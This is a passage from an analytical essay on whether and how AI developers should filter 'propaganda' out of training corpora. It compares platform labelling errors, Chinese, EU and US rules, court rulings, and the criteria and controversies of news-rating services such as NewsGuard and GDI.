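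Twitter shows what happens when one person can change the criterion. Its 2020 policy on state-affiliated media exempted publicly funded outlets with editorial independence, and named the BBC and NPR as examples. On 4 April 2023 Twitter labelled NPR "state-affiliated media" without warning, and somebody deleted NPR from the policy's list of exceptions. *Twitter just designated NPR as 'state-affiliated media'* (Bove, 2023) reports that Musk, who then owned and ran Twitter, had approved the change. He said the label "seems accurate".

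NPR noticed at once and pointed out that less than 1% of its budget came from federal sources. Its reporters also found another page on Twitter's site that still listed NPR as an exception (WHYY, *Twitter labels NPR's account as 'state-affiliated media', which is untrue*). Within days, Musk conceded in emails to an NPR journalist that the label might be inaccurate (Allyn, 2023, *Elon Musk says NPR's 'state-affiliated media' label might not have been accurate*). Twitter then changed it to "Government-funded Media" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk changes NPR's Twitter label to 'Government-funded Media'*). The BBC objected to a similar label, which Twitter changed to "publicly funded" (BBC News, *Elon Musk*).

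NPR left the platform anyway, and the dispute over a few wrong labels ended with Twitter removing many defensible ones as well. On 20 April it dropped all such labels, including those on RT, Sputnik and Xinhua, and the policy page disappeared from its site, according to Louisville Public Media's *Twitter removes all labels about government ties from NPR and other outlets* (2023).

### Facebook's rule on the origin of the coronavirus

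Facebook's rule on the origin of the coronavirus was closer to a corpus filter, because the company removed text instead of labelling it. In February 2021 Facebook added the claim that the virus was man-made to its list of false pandemic claims it would delete. It made the decision itself after consulting health organisations, including the World Health Organization. Facebook deleted these claims because it considered them false, which it judged by the prevailing expert view.

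Over the next few months, prominent scientists publicly called for a proper investigation of whether the virus had come from a laboratory. In late May President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to look into its origin, and Facebook dropped the rule the same day, citing the continuing investigations but not saying that the claim was true. Facebook had treated an open question as closed, and consulting experts did not prevent this mistake because the experts were themselves too confident. An AI laboratory that asked the same experts in February 2021 would have filtered out the same claim.

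### Which corrections would work for a corpus

Most of these corrections started with somebody who could see the decision and had a reason to object, but usually nobody is in that position with a corpus filter.

| What happened on a platform | Could it happen with a corpus? |
|---|---|
| NPR saw its label within a day | Only if the developer publishes its blocklist |
| NPR's reporters found the old policy text | Only if the developer publishes its rules and keeps old versions |
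| Outlets could appeal to Facebook with evidence | Yes for a blocked site, hardly for one page in a removed cluster |
| Maffick sued over a public label | Unlikely, since a secret removal makes no public claim about the outlet |
| NPR left Twitter in protest | No, because the developer has already removed the outlet's text |
| Facebook dropped a rule when the evidence changed | Yes for the next model, not for the current one |

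A publisher that objects to a filter has very little leverage. It could block the developer's crawler, but that would only complete the removal.

Secrecy protects a developer from some bad pressure. If Facebook had chosen its list in private, no outlet could have lobbied to delay it. But secrecy would also have kept NPR's evidence from reaching Twitter, and an honest developer needs that kind of evidence more than it needs protection from lobbyists.

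A change in the evidence is the hardest case, because a developer who restores removed documents must still retrain the model. Training TildeOpen took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, and anyone can download the finished model. Even if Tilde trained a corrected version, people who had already downloaded the old one could keep using it with its gaps.

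## Following a government's definition

A developer that doubts its right to decide what counts as propaganda can use a government's definition, as Tilde partly did when it blocked sites under EU sanctions. Governments have laws and regulators, and in democracies voters and courts can overrule the government. China, the European Union and the United States have all made relevant rules, though only China's explicitly cover the training corpus.

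### China's national standard

*Cybersecurity Technology* (China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, 2025) sets rules for the data behind public chatbots. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it in 2026. The "T" means that it is formally a recommendation, but it supports the registration process for chatbots that could influence public opinion. Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it.

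The main rule requires a company to check a random sample of a source before collecting text from it. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not use the source. It must sample again after collecting and drop any source that exceeds the limit. It must then filter all remaining text with keywords, classifiers or human checks.

A "source" can be a web domain, a data supplier or an entire open dataset, and the choice can greatly affect how much a company must discard. Suppose a Hong Kong news site has 1,000 articles, of which 60 break the rules. If the site counts as its own source, it is over the limit and the company loses all 1,000. If the same articles arrive inside a large open dataset that is 1% forbidden content, the dataset passes and the filter should remove only the 60.

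The standard lists 31 types of risk, and the first 29 count towards the 5% limit.

| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
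| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Gross scientific errors in medical information |

Regulators in many countries would recognise most of this list. It does not include propaganda, so a newspaper article scripted by the government would normally break no rule. Several of the political types protect the state from its critics. For example, an accurate foreign report about a massacre could "harm the national image", because that entry has no exception for true statements.

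This kind of filter can therefore increase the share of state propaganda in a corpus without adding any. If a quarter of the pages on a subject copy the state's text, and the filter deletes a third of all the pages because they criticize the state, the state's share rises from 25% to 37.5%.

An appendix describes how to check the filtering. Assessors review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also run keyword searches and classifiers over at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% must pass. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries, including 200 for each of the eight risks under "socialist core values", and companies should update it every week.

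Both checks count the forbidden text that the filter missed but not the acceptable text that it deleted, so a company could remove every page that mentions Taiwan and still pass. The drafters evidently know that excessive caution is a problem, because they test for it in a chatbot's answers. Companies need at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, including some about China's political system and history. But a model trained on only one side's account could still answer all of them.

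The standard also tells companies to combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably", without giving a ratio. "Foreign" here includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

It is unclear how closely companies follow these rules. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions whether the stricter ones are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release models. Tests of chatbots can't settle this. Reporters Without Borders, in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, found that three leading Chinese chatbots gave no information about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. But a program that screens a chatbot's answers would produce the same result even if the corpus included his writings.

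China also has an official collection of training text, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus. Version 4.0 came out in September 2026, according to *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026). Using ready-made text saves developers a lot of work, but they also accept its makers' selection, usually without seeing what was left out.

### The EU's bans on RT and Sputnik

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the European Union, which is made up of ministers from the member states, banned the broadcasting of five RT channels and Sputnik. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/350* (2022) justifies the ban mainly on the grounds that Russia's leaders controlled the outlets and that the outlets spread propaganda in support of the war.

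RT's French channel sued, so the Council had to defend both claims before fifteen judges of the General Court of the European Union. Their ruling, *Judgment of the General Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), is an unusually detailed official account of why one outlet's output counts as propaganda.

On control, the judges noted that the Russian state budget paid for almost all of RT France's parent organisation. RT's global editor-in-chief had described the group as an "information arm" to use against the West in wartime. At the hearing, the judges asked whether any law or public act guaranteed the channel's independence, and its representatives could not name one.

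To assess the content, the judges examined articles from before the invasion and broadcasts from its first four days. Many guests called the attack defensive, and presenters rarely challenged them. RT France also used the Kremlin's vocabulary, such as "special military operation". The channel submitted clips with other views, but the judges found that these did not make the coverage balanced overall.

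This is far more evidence than a labeller gets from a single web page. But the judges ruled only on a channel's coverage of a war, so a developer that blocks the whole domain goes beyond their findings about content.

The judges then asked whether the ban was a lawful limit on free expression. It had to have a legal basis, leave the essence of the right intact, serve a recognised public interest and be proportionate, and they decided it met all four conditions. They thought a warning banner would have done too little, and that banning only certain items on a rolling news channel would have been practically impossible. The second argument is much weaker for a training corpus, because a developer can examine text page by page and has months to do it.

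The judges also relied on the ban being temporary, since it was due to expire on 31 July 2022 unless the Council renewed it. In *Case Law, EU*, Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), two media-law scholars who condemn the invasion, raise serious doubts about the court's reasoning. One of their objections, as Ó Fathaigh (2022) summarises it in *Case Law EU RT France v. Council*, is that the Council had said the ban would last until the aggression ended. That objection has proved reasonable, since in June 2026 the Council extended the sanctions to 31 July 2027, as the Russian news agency Interfax (2026) reported. Ending the ban would not add RT's text to a model already trained without it.

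The list of banned outlets has also grown. The Council added eight in February 2025, according to the Irish media regulator (Coimisiún na Meán's *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine*). It has since extended the ban to sites that mirror banned content, as the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) announced. Each step may be justified, but Allen warns in *Censorship and Foreign Propaganda in the European Union* that governments can later misuse even defensible powers of censorship unless law and institutions firmly constrain them. A developer whose filter copies the list automatically would accept future additions without knowing what they are.

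### Whether the EU ban covers training

Bergmanis and colleagues write that the law required them to remove the sanctioned domains from TildeOpen's corpus, and they cite the regulation and the RT France judgment. If they are right, European developers cannot choose whether to include these outlets. The regulation forbids "operators" to broadcast the listed outlets' content, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to broadcasting it.

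Tilde could well be an operator. *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) concerns three Germans suspected of posting RT videos on a donation-funded blog on four occasions in 2023. The European Commission's guidance had limited the ban to people acting commercially or professionally. The judges rejected that limit and noted that the guidance isn't binding. They held that an operator is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, whether or not money is involved.

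It is much less clear that training a model counts as broadcasting. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) interpret broadcasting as distributing any type of content by any means, but always "to an audience". They apply the ban to search engines, caching services and social media, but do not mention AI training. When a developer copies an RT article into a private corpus and trains on it, no audience receives the article.

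The best argument for Tilde's reading is that training might "contribute" to a later broadcast. A model can memorise text, as DFRLab found when Llama 3.1 continued an RT article almost word for word. If a chatbot reproduces such an article for a customer in Riga, its operator has arguably made RT's content available there. But Bergmanis and colleagues' measurements suggest that TildeOpen seldom reproduces its training text. When given the first halves of 965 training documents, the model wrote continuations that on average differed clearly from the originals. Most of the 51 close matches were translations or code. A model that only absorbs an outlet's opinions, without reproducing its text, seems even further from broadcasting.

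Publishing the corpus would be riskier because anyone could then download the RT articles in it, which looks like making them available to the public in the ordinary sense.

Live search is even closer to what the ban is meant to stop. In 2026, Reporters Without Borders found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would reproduce material from sanctioned Russian outlets on request, according to The Insider. In another test, the British think tank Demos asked five models about stories from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that about 17% of the answers endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. A developer worried about sanctions should probably check its search tool before its training corpus.

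Bergmanis and colleagues at Tilde also write that the decisions of Latvia's media regulator bind the whole EU, but this claim is weaker. In its answers, the Commission links to lists from regulators in Lithuania, Austria and Estonia and from a Danish industry association, and describes them as "indicative and non-exhaustive". The lists help companies find banned sites, but the ban applies to the sanctioned outlets' content wherever it appears. So if the ban did cover training, a domain blocklist would not be enough to comply with it, because other sites reprint RT's articles.

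A cautious company might block the outlets anyway, because German law punishes breaches of the broadcasting ban with three months to five years in prison, and with at least a year for people who act professionally. Those penalties are a good reason to block the outlets, but doing so is still the company's choice. A developer that calls it an obligation directs criticism of its own decision to the EU.

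The Commission also allows journalists to use extracts from banned outlets to inform their audience objectively. So even on Tilde's reading, a developer would have little reason to remove a newspaper article that quotes RT to refute it.

### American rules on "woke AI"

The American government has instead set rules for the language models it buys. Under Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, federal agencies are to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

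The order concerns a model's answers and doesn't list text for developers to remove. A developer could comply by changing the model's instructions or its later training. It could also filter its corpus in the hope of winning a contract, but the order doesn't require this.

The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Contracts for language models are supposed to include the two principles, and a vendor that breaks them can lose the contract. Vendors can show compliance largely through documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. Agencies may also ask what a vendor did during pretraining, so the guidance could lead a vendor to disclose a corpus filter even though it doesn't require one.

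The wording of the neutrality principle is even-handed, but the order's examples are not. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to keep out, and lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. Many Americans regard these ideas as findings of social science, and many others as dogma. A neutral rule would have listed examples from several camps, or no examples. A later president could keep the two principles and replace the examples with the other side's.

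The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, because it may choose what its own staff use. Companies can also decline to sell to it. But training a separate model for federal agencies is expensive, so a large customer's preferences may end up in the model that everyone else uses.

### When American law used the word "propaganda"

American law has already tried to define propaganda. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 required people who worked for foreign interests to register. Its later definition of "political propaganda" covered almost any communication, true or false, meant to influence Americans about a foreign government's interests or about American foreign policy.

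In 1962 Congress used this definition in a law on foreign mail. Officials had to hold unsealed mail they judged to be "communist political propaganda" and send the addressee a card. They delivered the mail only if the addressee returned the card to request it. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher in New York, sued after officials detained a copy of the *Peking Review*.

The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the first time it had held that a federal statute violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The justices objected to making people ask the government for material it had officially condemned. A schoolteacher, for example, might be afraid to return the card.

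Under this law, Lamont knew that officials had stopped a magazine and could have received it by returning a card, whereas a chatbot's user isn't told what a corpus filter removed and can't request it. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a private filter would not violate it. But if the government ordered developers to remove foreign propaganda, *Lamont* would give users a serious argument that they have a right to receive it.

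The justices were more tolerant of the word "propaganda" in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian documentaries, two about acid rain and an Academy Award winner about nuclear war. The Justice Department had classed all three as political propaganda because a Canadian government agency distributed them, so they had to carry a notice about their foreign origin. The notice did not contain the word "propaganda".

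Keene submitted evidence, including an opinion poll, that the classification could damage a politician's reputation. The justices accepted that this harm was enough to let him sue, but ruled against him five to three. The majority reasoned that Congress had defined the term neutrally and that the law did not stop Keene from showing the films or explaining the notice to his audience. The dissenters replied that the public knows the ordinary meaning of "propaganda" and doesn't read statutory definitions.

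Congress removed the problem in 1995 by replacing "political propaganda" in the act with "informational materials". The dissenters seem to have understood the word better. Readers will likewise take a developer's list of "propaganda" sites as an accusation, even if the small print defines propaganda as text that a government paid for.

The ruling in *Meese* also depended on the films remaining available. Keeping foreign government text in a corpus and marking its origin is similar to what the majority allowed, while deleting it is closer to what the justices rejected in *Lamont*.

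### A developer's freedom to select text

American developers may also have constitutional protection against being told what to include. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large social platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases over both laws back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. A majority also wrote, as guidance, that choosing and arranging other people's posts into a feed is expression, and that a state may not interfere just because it would prefer a better balance of views.

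If choosing text for a corpus is similar, a state could not easily force a developer to include more conservative newspapers, or to remove RT, for the sake of balance. But the comparison is uncertain, because people see what a feed selects, while nobody reads a corpus and removing an article from it changes a model's answers only indirectly. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death was not prepared at that early stage to treat even a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

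In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it decide what qualifies. The same question applies to propaganda classifiers. A developer that wrote a detailed definition and had people check the labels would have a better claim to protection than one that asked a language model to remove "propaganda" and never looked at the results. Three other justices did not regard the majority's guidance as binding, so later courts may narrow it. Even a broad reading of the decision would protect developers only from the government.

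### The government as a party to the dispute

The best argument for following a democratic government is that voters can replace it and courts can check its evidence. RT France got a public judgment with reasons, which no publisher excluded by a developer's classifier has received. But the people affected by a filter don't all share one government. Latvians can vote out ministers who support the EU's list, but a Russian exile in Georgia can't vote out the government that puts their site on a national blocklist.

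| Rule | Reaches the corpus? | Court review | Covers the government's own propaganda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese standard | Yes | No independent court | No |
| EU broadcasting ban | Not clearly | Yes, as RT France showed | No |
| American purchasing order | Only indirectly | Largely untested | In principle, if a model favours it |

The main weakness of using a government's definition is that the government may not be independent. The EU was supporting Ukraine when it banned Russian state broadcasters, and the General Court accepted pressure on Russia as one of the ban's purposes. Such pressure can be a good reason for sanctions, but it is a poor reason for a label that claims to describe a text, because the label would have to change if the EU's foreign policy did. The conflict of interest is more severe in China, where the state decides which criticism of itself a model may learn from.

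A developer that sells worldwide can't follow every government's definition of propaganda. If it removed everything that any government objects to, independent reporting on wars would be among the first material removed. Regional rules are easier to apply to a chatbot's search results than to its training corpus, because search results can differ between countries.

Evidence is the most useful thing a developer can take from a government. The General Court's findings about who funded RT France and what it broadcast are public, dated and open to rebuttal. A developer can apply its own definition to those facts, check whether that definition would also cover outlets from friendly governments, and take responsibility for what it removes.

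Governments can also influence developers without ordering deletions. The Institute of the Estonian Language, the state body behind the 2026 benchmark of resistance to Russian propaganda, tests finished models and leaves developers to decide how to improve them. Estonia is hardly neutral, since it supported the Council in the RT France case. But a benchmark removes nothing from anyone's corpus, and critics who find its questions slanted can write their own and test the same models.

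## Using the ratings of outside organisations

A developer can also take its labels from private organisations that rate news outlets. These organisations are neither the model's developer nor a government, and most publish their criteria. But the six best-known raters set out to measure reliability, political lean or state control, not propaganda itself. An outlet can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a partisan magazine can be factually accurate, as can a state news agency's report on a flood.

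### What the raters measure

| Rater | What it measures | Who rates | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Reliability, from 0 to 100 | About 50 journalists | Technology, advertising and AI companies, and subscribers |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Political lean and factual accuracy, separately | A small team around its founder | Members, donors and data customers |
| Ad Fontes Media | Reliability and political lean, separately | Panels of three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right | Data customers and subscribers |
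| AllSides | Political lean only | Politically mixed panels, and readers who see articles without the outlet's name | Members, donors and data customers |
| Global Disinformation Index (GDI) | Risk that an outlet spreads disinformation | Analysts, with the help of software | Advertising technology companies and donors, formerly including governments |
| State Media Monitor | Government control | Researchers at a non-profit centre | Mostly grants |

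Ad Fontes analysts score individual articles, and the company averages those scores into a rating for the outlet. AllSides says its ratings have nothing to do with accuracy, so a developer who used them to drop outlets at both ends of the scale would be removing outlets for their opinions rather than for inaccuracy. Media Bias/Fact Check has rated more than 11,000 sources, according to its *Media News Daily* (2026), and sells access to its data. A developer could use its "questionable sources" category as a ready-made blocklist.

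Outlets can dispute most of these ratings because they can see them. Media Bias/Fact Check, for instance, has a form for requesting a new review. The Global Disinformation Index is the exception, since it doesn't publish the list it licenses to advertisers.

### How NewsGuard reaches a score

NewsGuard markets its ratings for training AI models. Its analysts check each site against nine criteria and award all or none of the points for each, according to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*.

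| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish significant amounts of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

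NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. A site that repeatedly publishes falsehoods should fail the first criterion and probably the second, since false content can count against both. If it fails both but passes the other seven, it scores exactly 60, which NewsGuard describes as "Credible with Exceptions", and a developer who removed everything below 60 would keep it. Anyone mainly worried about falsehoods should therefore ask for the result on the first criterion instead of the total.

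Some of NewsGuard's criteria suit a careful reader better than a corpus builder. Established sites normally need to publish at least one correction a year to earn the 12.5 points for correcting errors. Some publications have told NewsGuard that they withhold their writers' names out of fear, so an exile newspaper could lose points for protecting its reporters.

Ownership also affects the reliability score. A private site that accurately quotes somebody's false claim generally keeps its 22 points if it doesn't present the claim as fact, though it may lose the 18 for responsible reporting. A government-owned outlet that uncritically quotes its own government's false claim can lose the 22 as well, especially if no charter protects its independence. The lower score is a reasonable warning for readers, but two sites could print the same sentence and get different scores.

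NewsGuard's procedure is fairer to publishers than anything an AI laboratory is known to offer. Its analysts ask a site for comment before failing it on any criterion. NewsGuard then publishes the reply with a written explanation and the names of the writer and editors. It also posts publishers' complaints and takes no money from the sites it rates. But a developer who filtered a corpus by NewsGuard's ratings would use only the score, and would block content without informing anyone. This would conflict with NewsGuard's stated purpose, which is to inform readers and not to block content.

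Outside ratings also leave out many sources. NewsGuard rates about 35,000, which it selects mainly for their popularity in nine countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Australia and New Zealand. A developer building a corpus in 34 European languages would find ratings for relatively few local newspapers.

### Sales to AI developers

*A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that NewsGuard first offered its ratings to AI companies in February 2023. It suggested using them in supervised learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from examples of good answers. NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* now advertises the ratings both for training and for choosing which sources a chatbot consults. The Blaze's *NewsGuard sells misinformation detection tool to Microsoft* reports that Microsoft bought a separate NewsGuard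 catalogue of false claims to train its Bing chatbot. These sources don't show that any developer has used the ratings to remove documents from a pretraining corpus.

Selling data to AI companies complicates NewsGuard's independence, because it also publishes audits of chatbots. It has launched a chatbot of its own too. NewsGuard says the chatbot will share revenue with the news publishers it cites, so the company will have business ties to some of the outlets it rates. The American government has also licensed NewsGuard's data on foreign disinformation, but the company says it has signed no such contract since 2021.

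Sibarium, writing in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, objects mainly to the results. NewsGuard gives *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice the score of Newsmax, a conservative American channel. The score includes points for labelling advertisements and naming editors, which a state newspaper can earn as easily as anyone else. That makes the gap less strange, though it would look absurd in a measure of propaganda. The comparison is a good reason not to use a reliability score as a propaganda label, whether or not NewsGuard has been fair to Newsmax.

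### How far the raters agree

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (*PNAS Nexus*). They found that the ratings generally correlated highly, and merged them into one scale covering 11,520 sites. A developer who wants a rough ranking of outlets by reliability would therefore get a similar one from most raters. Raters can still disagree sharply about a particular outlet, so the choice of rater can matter a great deal to that outlet.

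Agreement does not answer the charge that all the raters share a bias. A rating can be written as

*R* = *Q* + *B* + *E*

where *Q* is the outlet's real quality, *B* is any bias that all the raters share and *E* is the individual rater's own error. Comparing raters reveals only *E*. If every rater took 20 points off every conservative outlet, their ratings would still agree. A shared bias is plausible, because many raters come from the same profession and rely on the same fact-checkers.

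Language models are an example of raters that agree with one another without being very accurate. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rate news sites. The models' ratings correlated at an average of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with those of human experts. A developer who asked several models to rate outlets would therefore be wrong to treat their agreement as confirmation.

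### Whether a gap between camps shows bias

Conservatives have long complained that the raters favour the left. Vazquez (2021), in *STUDY*, made this charge against NewsGuard for the Media Research Center, a conservative media watchdog. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same criteria to everyone and that Fox News and the *New York Post* outscore the liberal channel MSNBC, as The Blaze reports. Neither argument is strong evidence, because a gap in scores between left and right could arise from one side's outlets publishing more falsehoods, and a biased rater could still give high scores to a few outlets it disfavoured.

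Better evidence comes from judges whom conservatives have less reason to distrust. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 American election. Users who supported Trump shared far more links to low-quality news sites than those who supported Biden. This held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites instead of experts, and even when only Republicans did. The researchers found a similar pattern in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

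So at least part of the gap probably reflects a real difference in quality. But the study measured what people shared, which depends heavily on a few popular sites, and it can't show that the raters have the size of the gap right. It also doesn't show that any individual rating is correct. An accurate conservative magazine shouldn't be excluded from a corpus because other conservative sites are unreliable.

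### How nine million pages changed category

Rating state control takes judgment, even though ownership and funding are matters of record, because the rating depends on who controls the editing. One of State Media Monitor's four independent levels is "independent state funded and managed", which covers outlets that a government pays for and runs but whose editing it leaves alone.

One such judgment was the 2025 reclassification of the US Agency for Global Media, Voice of America's parent body, as controlled. The agency also oversees Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Radio Free Asia and the broadcasts to Cuba. There was a good case for changing the label, since President Trump had ordered the agency cut back to the legal minimum that March and managers had put most of Voice of America's staff on leave.

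Li, Haider and colleagues built a dataset of 15.7 million English-language pages from American state and public media since 2013, counting repeated crawls of the same page. The new label moved 58.3% of them, about 9.2 million pages, into the controlled group, although their text had not changed.

| English pages from controlled outlets, by country | 2024 label for the US agency | 2025 label for the US agency |
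|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | about 9.2 million |
| Russia | 8.3 million | 8.3 million |
| China | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |

A developer that removed every outlet labelled as controlled would have removed no American pages using the older label. Using the newer label, it would have removed more American pages than Russian ones, and most of those American pages would date from years when the same raters considered the agency independent.

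Outside ratings can also fail to identify controlled outlets. No Polish pages count as controlled in the dataset, yet many critics accused Poland's previous government, which lost power in 2023, of turning public television into its mouthpiece.

Developers could account for changes in an outlet's rating by giving each page the label its outlet had when the page appeared. Li, Haider and colleagues plan to do this for earlier crawls, and State Media Monitor's website already shows labels for the three previous years. A developer would still need a reliable date for each page, and would have to guess the labels for years before the ratings began.

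### The anonymous PropOrNot list

On 24 November 2016, two weeks after Trump's first election victory, the *Washington Post* reported on research by PropOrNot, a group that had listed more than 200 websites it said routinely spread Russian propaganda to American readers. The sites ranged from the right-wing Drudge Report to left-wing and antiwar sites such as Truthout and Consortium News.

PropOrNot defined its targets by their behaviour, such as echoing themes from Russian state media, and said it didn't matter whether a site's writers knew they were doing so. This avoided guessing at intent, but an American who opposed intervention in Syria for their own reasons could end up on the list because the Kremlin opposed it too. PropOrNot's members stayed anonymous, saying they feared Russian hackers. The fear was understandable in 2016, but the anonymity left the accused sites unable to check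 who was judging them, with what expertise or on whose behalf.

The journalists Ben Norton and Glenn Greenwald compared PropOrNot's list to a McCarthyite blacklist, and Naked Capitalism, a financial blog on the list, demanded a retraction. In December, after PropOrNot had removed some sites, the *Post* said in an added note that it did not vouch for the group's findings about any individual outlet. The list is now remembered mainly as a warning, and PropOrNot's members have still not publicly identified themselves.

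### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard's most serious dispute is with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer regulator. In late 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of nearly all the company's work since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued the agency in February 2026, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

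The FTC treats this as a competition issue. It says the largest advertising agencies agreed on common "brand safety" standards instead of competing over them, and so cut off money from political views they disliked. Its April 2026 complaint against three agencies also described the role of firms such as NewsGuard and GDI. *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the FTC told the court hearing NewsGuard's case that the company could not show retaliation and had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks.

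NewsGuard (2026) answers in its complaint that it is not the government's role to correct what it regards as bias in private speech, and cites *Moody v. NetChoice*. It says outlets from across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. One was Consortium News, which had also been on PropOrNot's list.

In April 2026 the FTC dropped its demand for records, saying that settlements with the agencies had made the records unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made matters worse by cutting it off from customers. The next day a judge refused to block the FTC's actions for now, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in early October the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about that harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

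The settlements now cover all of the largest agencies. According to the FTC, the last, with Havas, took effect after one commissioner voted for it and the other did not vote. The settlements bar agencies from using lists that sort publishers by political viewpoint or journalistic standards, unless an advertiser expressly asks for its own list. The agencies may not offer that list to other clients, and an outside monitor will check on them for five years, according to Proskauer's *Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk*.

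These orders do not bind AI developers, but the FTC's theory might apply to several laboratories that agreed to filter their corpora with one shared list. A laboratory that chose a list on its own would look more like the advertiser in the exception. Each side has a fair point about legitimacy. A private rater can cost an outlet much of its income without any public mandate, and a regulator that punishes raters for their judgments is itself deciding which judgments are acceptable. If NewsGuard sells less to advertisers, it may come to depend more on AI companies, which would make its audits of their chatbots harder to trust.

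### The actions against GDI

GDI built its business on a "dynamic exclusion list", a regularly updated list of sites where it advises companies not to advertise. In December 2022 it also published a report on American news sites. The ten it considered riskiest were mostly conservative or libertarian, and included the *New York Post* and *Reason* magazine. GDI's defenders point out that the report measured risk, partly from articles with the outlet's name removed, and did not accuse every site of publishing disinformation. They also argue that advertisers may spend their money where they like. After critical press coverage in early 2023, Microsoft's advertising business suspended its use of GDI's data, and a foundation funded by the American government stopped supporting GDI.

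In 2024 the British online magazine *UnHerd* revealed that the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) had put the magazine on its exclusion list, largely over articles by writers critical of transgender activism. NewsGuard gave the same magazine 92.5 out of 100. The two ratings could differ this much because GDI's definition of disinformation includes harmful "adversarial narratives", which can consist of true statements. Critics saw this as punishing an opinion, while GDI saw it as protecting people at risk of harm. A developer who bought the list as a guide to accuracy would have taken GDI's side in that argument, perhaps without knowing it.

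In December 2025 the State Department barred GDI's head, Clare Melford, from the United States, along with four other Europeans it accused of promoting censorship of Americans. GDI called the ban an attack on free speech. The FTC's settlements with the advertising agencies have since restricted the use of lists like GDI's in its main market.

New documents have prolonged the dispute. In September 2022 GDI proposed to USAID, the American aid agency, that GDI's ratings of outlets in three countries should influence the outlets' advertising revenue, search rankings and access to platforms. Officials doubted the plan's immediate value and said they first needed a tool for analysing social media, according to emails described in International Business Times UK's *'Not What We Need Right Now'* (2026). The plan did not go ahead, but it shows how easily a rating made for one purpose can be used for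 others.

### Exclusion lists for language models

In October 2026 the Global Disinformation Index suggested a dynamic exclusion list for chatbots, much narrower than the advertising list. It would cover only sites that investigators have attributed to known malicious state actors. A developer could check the evidence for each attribution, and an honest magazine with unpopular opinions should not end up on the list. Outsiders would need to see the list to confirm this.

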